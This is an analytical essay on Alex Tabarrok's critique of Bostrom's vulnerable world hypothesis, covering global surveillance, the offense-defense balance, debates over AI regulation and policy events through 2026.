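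Bostrom expects invention to continue. Secure rulers might allow it, since growth would bring them more revenue and surveillance would give them less reason to fear the newly rich. But governments today tolerate disruptive growth partly because rival countries would otherwise overtake them, and a world state would have no rivals. Bostrom himself lists the loss of beneficial competition between states as a drawback of global governance. Tabarrok's prediction is plausible, but one example from feudal Europe is weak evidence for it.

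### Could the powers be temporary?

The commenter who raised the deployment objection thought Tabarrok was wrong to assume a permanent regime. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", a period of unusually high existential risk that could end for reasons other than surveillance. If so, it might be best to have unusually strong surveillance and enforcement only for a while and only for certain activities. A properly designed authority would also aim at what is best overall, without confusing that with its own survival. The commenter argued only that people can favor more surveillance without favoring an extreme and permanent form of it, and was not recommending any of these measures.

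Tabarrok replied that temporary powers are an option only if people can reliably take them back. He expected this to be extremely difficult because rulers have so many reasons to hold on to power. He also complained that Bostrom describes no institution that would use its powers wisely and then step down.

Bostrom's paper supports him here by quoting a warning from Sanchez (2013) that an "architecture of surveillance" would be hard to dismantle once it existed, even if officials had respected the law for many years. The commenter's proposal also depends on the danger passing. If attack still beats defense at technological maturity, people would need the surveillance indefinitely. Tabarrok argues in the first half of the essay that protective technology is on its way. Someone who accepts that argument could reasonably want surveillance until the technology arrives, provided there was a credible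 way to end it.

### Loyalty to the mandate

So far Tabarrok has assumed that the rulers are trying to do their job. He then asks what would keep them doing it, and calls this the alignment problem, after the problem of making an AI system pursue its designers' goals. Every ambitious group would want control of a world state, whether or not it cared about existential risk. The winners might be an oligarchy, or a movement devoted to one religion or race, and they could preside over billions of deaths and still succeed by their own standards. Tabarrok sees no historical evidence that any state has stayed committed to reducing global catastrophic risk, and plenty that states serve some powerful part of their population.

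Tabarrok says that Bostrom provides no mechanism to prevent this, though Bostrom does sketch some safeguards. One is to require the consent of several parties. Another, described in a note, is software that would send anonymized footage of a suspicious act to 100 random citizens and show it to the authorities only if at least 10 of them thought it deserved investigation. Such measures might stop an officer from spying on a neighbor, but they would do much less against a government that could change the rules. Bostrom concedes in another note that somebody might subvert even a well-intentioned project while carrying it out.

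### Reasons to build black balls

Tabarrok argues next that a world state would develop dangerous technologies itself. Its rulers would want to stay as far ahead of their subjects as possible, so they would hold back everyone else's technology while advancing their own. They would have little use for inventions that improve ordinary lives and would seek ones that help them control or destroy, such as biological weapons, killer drones and geoengineering. He told Zach that such a state would not need to stop pandemics to remain rich and powerful, and might even create them. If he is right, the rulers would deliberately develop the technologies Bostrom calls black balls and prevent other people from developing defenses against them.

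Tabarrok treats nuclear weapons and AI as basic requirements of Bostrom's design. For nuclear weapons this is an overstatement. Bostrom's most obvious solution to a nuclear standoff is for the global authority to order every weapon dismantled and send inspectors, and he mentions letting that authority hold an arsenal as an alternative. Tabarrok accepts that nuclear weapons might be less dangerous without conflict between states, but he points to very deadly wars within a single country, including the American Civil War and Japan's Sengoku period. A nuclear strike on a rebellious province would kill as many people as one on a foreign country.

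Tabarrok argues that using AI software to monitor everyone would itself be a massive existential risk. He claims that AI safety researchers "all agree" it would be disastrous to train an AI on most of what people see and hear and let it send out armed soldiers. A commenter replied that Tabarrok gave no evidence for this, that some researchers had surely never considered the question, and that many would disagree. Some of them hope for a future in which a properly aligned superintelligence has that kind of access, or could get it. Tabarrok conceded that he had no survey, but argued that hopes for an aligned superintelligence are irrelevant because the AI in Bostrom's paper is "just a machine learning classifier" that helps a human government.

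This reply weakens his own argument. If the software only sorts video and passes suspicious cases to a human officer, it is hard to see why it would be a massive existential risk. If it is powerful enough to be one, the commenters could reasonably ask what else it could do. The weaker version would still be dangerous, but because of the people who would control it.

A fair comparison would also include what governments do now. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has rivals to fear. Rulers of the whole world would have less reason to race for new weapons, and a contagious weapon could easily spread to their own supporters. Tabarrok shows that world rulers would have some motive to build black balls, but not that it would be stronger than the motives governments already have.

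### Power without will

Tabarrok's last argument comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that assumes voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives like everybody else. He agrees with Bostrom that markets and separate nations will do too little about global risks, because much of the benefit of reducing them goes to foreigners and people not yet born. But he doubts a world state would do better. Few countries have a national carbon tax or charge drivers for congestion, and most spend billions subsidizing cars and fossil fuels. Farm subsidies are even more common, although they increase carbon emissions, aquifer depletion and fertilizer runoff into rivers.

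Conflict between nations can explain why a government does too little about a harm that crosses its borders, but not why it pays people to cause more of that harm. Tabarrok argues that governments do this because a small group gains a lot from each subsidy, while the cost is spread too thinly for everyone else to organize against it. A world state could spread the cost over billions more people and so get away with worse policies. It would also have more layers of bureaucracy, and each voter would have even less reason to follow what it does.

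This argument fits Type-2b dangers such as severe global warming, where powerful industries profit from the damage, better than dangers from which nobody with influence profits. Even when industries do profit, governments sometimes solve the problem, and Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that dealt with ozone depletion. His case for preventive policing covers only acts that nearly everyone condemns, including powerful people. No lobby favors letting a lone attacker release a plague, and rulers could die of it too. They might still neglect the threat or use the surveillance system for something else, but farm subsidies are weak evidence that they would want the attack to succeed.

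Tabarrok accuses Bostrom of assuming that a state with the power to do good will do it. He cites Bostrom's remark that with effective global governance the solution to a dangerous arms race "becomes trivial", because the authority can forbid states to use the technology destructively. A commenter replied that people can fail to adopt a trivial solution, and that "effective" might already mean governance aimed at the right goals.

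The charge that Bostrom conflates power with will is unfair. He writes that states may have incentives not to regulate dangerous activities "even if they have the capability to do so", and that a world government may be more prone than national ones to "bureaucratic sclerosis or political drift away from the public interest". Tabarrok quoted the second remark himself in the comments. But Tabarrok can legitimately complain that when Bostrom concludes that the two capacities would be enough to stabilize most vulnerabilities, he leaves out the chance that rulers would neglect or abuse them. The conclusion holds if "effective" governance means governance that does the right thing, but nobody yet knows how to build a world government of that kind.

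### Reception and two other replies to Bostrom

One reader thanked Tabarrok for explaining in detail why people shouldn't give up on liberalism even when facing existential threats, and found the point about the convergent goals of police states insightful. Another upvoted the essay strongly and asked for further reading. The Forum's topic page, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, lists the essay with 66 points and 18 comments.

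The economist Robin Hanson had answered Bostrom's working paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), almost four years before Tabarrok. Bostrom had chosen to say little about the downsides of governance because he considered them well known. Hanson objected that if Bostrom was looking for new benefits of stronger governance, somebody should look for new harms as well. Tabarrok does this in much of the second half of his essay.

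Hanson also questioned whether the danger is growing. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, and he later added that the researcher Anders Sandberg had found no strong trend either. The lack of a trend would lower v in the inequality above, though a black ball could arrive without one. Hanson warned that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. That warning applies to Tabarrok too, since he sets one extreme scenario against another.

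Catherine Brewer posted *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the Forum on 1 August 2022, two weeks after Tabarrok's essay. She starts from the best case, in which good people run a global, democratically approved and extremely effective surveillance system, and argues that even this would discourage free thought and unconventional behavior. She then drops the favorable assumptions one at a time. Tabarrok mostly worries about a surveillance state that works too well, but Brewer also considers one that works badly. People who trusted it might neglect other defenses and so be less prepared when it missed an attack. She adds that anyone bent on mass harm would have a reason to seek a job inside the system. Brewer concludes, without much confidence, that surveillance is probably a bad idea. She considers only Type-1 dangers, for which she thinks the case for surveillance is strongest.

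## The decentralized alternatives and their application to AI (2022 to 2026)

Tabarrok wants researchers, companies and donors to decide for themselves which technologies are worth developing. He thinks anyone convinced that AI safety research matters most should keep doing it and keep trying to persuade others. He would rather speed up good technologies than ban bad ones. He calls for more research on coordination mechanisms and accepts moderate international agreements that connect countries, fund useful technology and put pressure on violent states. But he thinks political campaigns for differential development, including campaigns about AI, are probably a poor use of time.

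John von Neumann took a similar view of bans in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay that inspired Tabarrok. He thought prohibition would fail because invention can hardly be separated from scientific inquiry, and because people would accept such restraint only after the disasters they feared had happened. Even the Second World War had not disillusioned them enough, since the worst-hit areas had rebuilt their industry. Tabarrok found von Neumann's appeal to day-to-day judgment unsatisfying but didn't say exactly why. One obvious gap is that it leaves open whose judgment should count, and Tabarrok's answer is that many people should decide separately.

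### Steering by governments and by individuals

Tabarrok agrees that it would be ideal to hold back each black ball until its antidote was ready. He doubts that governments can do it, because they would have to identify the right technologies, avoid restricting neighboring ones, and stop interest groups from shaping the rules in their favor.

Dangerous technologies are hard to identify because the distant effects of research are uncertain. If AI kills billions of people, the basic design of the modern computer will turn out to have been a black ball, though nobody could have predicted that. Some dangerous technologies also protect against other dangers. Controlling the climate could do great harm, but it might help people survive a supervolcano or a nuclear winter.

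Imprecision can cancel a rule's benefit even when regulators choose the right target. Suppose a danger would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 30. A rule that delays the danger by 5 years and the antidote by 8 would lengthen the window of vulnerability from 20 years to 23.

Tabarrok's example is laser enrichment of uranium, a cheaper method that could be used for both power stations and bombs. If the United States or the United Nations banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea and Iran might not. The ban would then hold back peaceful use more than military use, even if it slowed nuclear technology as a whole.

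This is a fair warning about who obeys rules, but the example is weaker than it looks. Cheap reactor fuel does not protect anyone from nuclear bombs, so losing it adds little existential risk unless the extra wealth or clean energy matters a great deal. Peaceful work can also help weapons programs. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a civilian enrichment project in the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs. A ban that only law-abiding companies obeyed might still have kept such designs from existing.

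The commenter who raised the deployment objection thought Tabarrok was far too pessimistic about steering. The commenter argued that in many cases people can already make a good guess about whether a technology will raise or lower risk, and would probably stand by that guess after another 10,000 hours of research. When they can't, the commenter said, they should try to learn more and avoid speeding things up in the meantime.

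Tabarrok replied that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country still has them. He denied wanting everyone to charge ahead blindly. He argued that individual decisions are better because they are more voluntary, competition constrains them, and other people's different choices hedge against each mistake.

That hedge works well when the mistake is neglecting something useful, since one laboratory can pick up what another has missed, but badly when the mistake is building something that can kill everyone. If 100 laboratories each have a 99 percent chance of leaving a black ball alone, the chance that all of them do so is only 37 percent. A government deciding for everyone might choose wrongly, but when laboratories decide separately, the least cautious one chooses for the rest. This is a serious gap in Tabarrok's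 proposal, and moral persuasion fills only part of it.

Tabarrok's preference for funding over bans is easier to defend. He argues that even if officials choose technologies to fund more or less at random, the public still gains because most inventions benefit people other than the inventor. This is a good argument about welfare but a weaker one about existential risk, because research on cheaper vaccine manufacturing might, as he points out, also make pathogens cheaper to produce.

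Tabarrok also sees some value in international rules, though he opposes world government. He grants that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons technology, and that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies might achieve some easy gains. This is close to the practical first steps that Bostrom recommends, and the two differ mainly over whether to go further.

### Whether defense keeps up

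Decentralized progress is safer if defense usually keeps pace with attack. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Tabarrok argues that history gives little reason to expect defense to fall behind. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. He tentatively suggests that the balance holds because attackers also have to defend themselves, as when an invader must hold conquered land or a hacker needs good security.

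Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agreed that this question is a crux in the debate about whether people could defend themselves against a misaligned AI. Commenters objected to the evidence, arguing that cannons made castles much less useful and that machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. They also argued that the death rate depends on how often leaders choose to fight, so it can stay level while technology changes the balance a great deal. Another commenter said that rapid-fire guns and explosives have greatly increased the number of people a lone attacker can kill.

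That last objection matters most for Bostrom's argument, because his Type-1 dangers come from individuals and small groups, who may have nothing to defend. A long record of wars between armies doesn't show what happens when one person can do as much damage as an army, and an average that ends in 2013 is weak evidence about an extreme event that has never happened.

In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), Tabarrok adds the economic argument that people can afford to spend more on stopping a new weapon when it threatens greater losses. He compares fears about new weapons to predictions that dwindling oil supplies would wreck civilization. Those predictions failed because people responded to high prices by finding substitutes and new sources. Likewise, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any effective defense that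 costs less than the ships it would lose.

The mechanism works only if a defense exists and there is enough time to buy it, so it restates the antidote premise in terms of prices. It also works best when one owner bears the loss. A navy pays to protect its own ship, but much of the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to people other than the buyer, and Tabarrok accepts that markets provide too little of goods like this.

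Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In these models, greater investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders once investment is high enough. This offers Tabarrok some hope about the long run, but people might have to pass through a dangerous stage first.

Two October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, illustrate both sides. Researchers found them by auditing PHP with AI models, and its developers released emergency fixes, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). But word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, 2026). *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain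 elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Although defenders found the flaws and had a fix, every site stayed exposed until someone installed it. Vaccines and stronger buildings would take far longer to provide than a software patch, which can be copied in minutes.

Tabarrok again favored invention in *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination* (2025). An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. He discusses Pittsburgh, which passed a smoke law in 1941 but put off enforcing it until 1947 and made concessions to industry. He credits the city's cleaner air mainly to natural gas and diesel trains. He adds that even with perfect coordination, people in 1905 would have had to choose between dirty air and too little energy.

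He concedes that leaded gasoline is a counterexample, because getting lead out of cars took government emission rules. A commenter added that solar panels became cheap after decades of public research and subsidies, and that the existence of substitutes was not enough to make countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals. The examples support inventing substitutes and then requiring their use where necessary more than they support relying on invention alone. This is because people switched to gas and diesel partly for their own benefit, while protection against a rare catastrophe may bring its buyer no everyday advantage.

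### The case against AI regulation

In an appendix to the 2022 essay, Tabarrok applies his argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He accepts that companies plausibly develop AI capabilities too fast, because they don't bear all of the risk themselves. In theory, benevolent planners could help by slowing work on capabilities relative to work on safety.

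In practice, he argues, politicians would first have to care about risks that fall mostly on foreigners and future people. They would then have to regulate in everyone's interest, but he predicts they would more likely promote military AI or protect large technology companies with entry barriers, stronger intellectual property rights and government contracts. Finally, they would have to target the right work, which is difficult because experts disagree about where the danger lies and safety research overlaps with capabilities research. For example, a company might invent a useful safety tool while trying to control its product, or a safety researcher might discover how to make AI more powerful.

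Tabarrok expands on this in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He points out that governments strictly controlled nuclear technology but still raced to build weapons, while civilian nuclear power stagnated. He also doubts that lawmakers understand safety advocates' warnings. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs.

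His main historical warning is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the American law that requires environmental reviews of federal projects and permits. Environmentalists won sweeping powers in the 1970s, but Tabarrok says NEPA now obstructs clean energy, and oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. Large companies can also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. He argues that if one of the most successful reform movements hurt its own cause, AI safety advocates should not expect to do much better, especially since many of them want a similar permit system.

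*The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* reports that NEPA also caused long delays to the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in the 1970s, and that the futurist Herman Kahn complained about it holding up refineries, petroleum and natural gas along with nuclear and geothermal power. So the law did not favor fossil fuels from the start. That fits Tabarrok's claim that interest groups can redirect a rule over time, but it also shows that a rule can restrain powerful industries for years.

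On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter tlevin replied that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default, not that campaigning for particular rules does harm. To show harm, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would have to explain why NEPA is a better guide than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals. Tabarrok answered that even a narrow campaign spreads fear that others can use to promote bad policies. Another commenter pointed out that the realistic alternative to good proposals may be bad regulation made without input from anyone who cares about catastrophe.

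The debate on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, was sharper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, objected that advocates of regulation already knew about government failure and wanted to try regulation because they thought the alternative was worse. He proposed that companies publish what their internal systems can do and explain why they believe those systems are safe. His most ambitious option was a single AGI project under the United Nations. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, partly agreed with Tabarrok. He thought the strongest proposed controls carried a significant risk of totalitarianism, or of governments handling alignment worse than companies would.

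When someone asked why firms focused on the next quarter's profits should do better, Tabarrok answered that asset prices reflect the future. A retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price. But the sale price reflects only losses to the owner. Shareholders in an AI company can lose no more than their shares are worth, however many other people its product harms. Tabarrok admits that firms' incentives are badly misaligned, so he needs to show that regulation would make them worse. His evidence suggests that broad licensing could do that, but that a simple duty to disclose is much less likely to.

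In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He is skeptical of AI regulation in general but wants targeted rules to prevent catastrophe. He is puzzled by writers who agree with him in principle but oppose actual bills.

### The prediction and later events

Some of Tabarrok's specific complaints are out of date. In 2022, he wrote that the European Union's planned AI rules were so imprecise that they covered most scientific research. The final AI Act of 2024 corrected much of this problem by exempting systems developed solely for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a product goes on the market. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, as he would have expected.

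The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fits his prediction about military AI more closely. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, explains that Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court voted two to one in September 2026 to uphold the label, although a California court had found that a parallel label under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

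This shows a government resisting limits on its own use of AI, but it does not show that regulating companies makes military AI more dangerous. David Mathers made this point on the Forum in 2024. He argued that the amount of government is not a single quantity, because a state can restrict private laboratories while spending heavily on military AI. Slower commercial research might even slow military AI, which builds on it.

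Evidence about incumbents is more mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Noah wants regulation but also warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

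The worry is reasonable, because rich companies can afford testing more easily than newcomers can. But the proposed rules would also delay the leading companies' own products, and a company can ask for a rule because it benefits the public as well as itself. The proposal is at most evidence that incumbents want to shape regulation. Tabarrok predicted that governments would give incumbents what they wanted, but in this case a presidential adviser attacked the proposal.

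An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 counts against a simple version of Tabarrok's view. It created a 30-day review period for AI models. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, quotes one policy specialist who called the period a "reasonable compromise" and another who was fairly confident the order was a mistake. The first also noted that Anthropic had been using a powerful model internally for about a month before the government knew of it. A 30-day review is far short of the principled slowdown that Tabarrok thought unlikely, but it shows more attention to safety than he expected from governments in 2024.

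Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, describes a Congress eager for strict rules and a White House that prefers light regulation. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, notes that the European Union is delaying parts of its own act. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, agrees with Tabarrok that rivalry between states is driving AI policy but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that governments afraid of falling behind have been dismantling safety oversight, and that racing without safeguards makes them less secure. If he is right, the motives Tabarrok distrusts can lead to too little regulation as easily as to the wrong kind.

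### Other middle courses

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's worry seriously but hopes to keep the benefits of a liberal society. He wants to redesign markets and other institutions so that self-interest favors protective technology, because safety is partly a public good and markets supply too little of it. One possibility is a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. This approach addresses a weakness in Tabarrok's plan, which relies heavily on the goodwill of researchers and donors. But a government would have to set the tax, and Tabarrok cites how few countries have a carbon tax as his example of failure.

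Nielsen also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would protect existing liberties while detecting catastrophic threats. He is encouraged by how little thought has gone into this, because most surveillance systems have lacked outside oversight and competition. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. But Apple has competitors and must obey courts, and a world authority might face neither constraint. Nielsen doesn't propose a design, so he doesn't yet answer Tabarrok's objection that rulers would change the safeguards.

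Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, holds a view closer to Tabarrok's. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, speeding up technologies that make defense easier without concentrating power. Nielsen likes the idea but says that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make markets reward it.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin went further than Tabarrok would. He suggested legal liability for people who build, deploy or use AI. If that was not enough, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies, which could not authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. This would partly address the worry about capture, because no government or favored company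 could exempt itself. The scheme would still require a powerful international arrangement and someone to decide when to use it.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for *Global Policy* around 2024, the astronomer Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's remedies. One is a map of possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that people could locate black balls before drawing them. He compares this to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car, which need not include every part. A reliable map would ease Tabarrok's doubts about whether regulators can pick the right targets, but it could also guide attackers. Nielsen warns that naming a dangerous possibility can help bring it about, and says that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of leading AI companies.

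Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization by opposing totalitarianism and helping extremists abandon their beliefs. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence about real attackers, and by Bostrom's estimate even halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. But Ćirković also describes a possible vicious circle in which growing surveillance drives more people to extremism and governments respond with still more surveillance. If he is right, a panopticon would create some of the attackers it was meant to catch, an objection Tabarrok does not include in his case against it.
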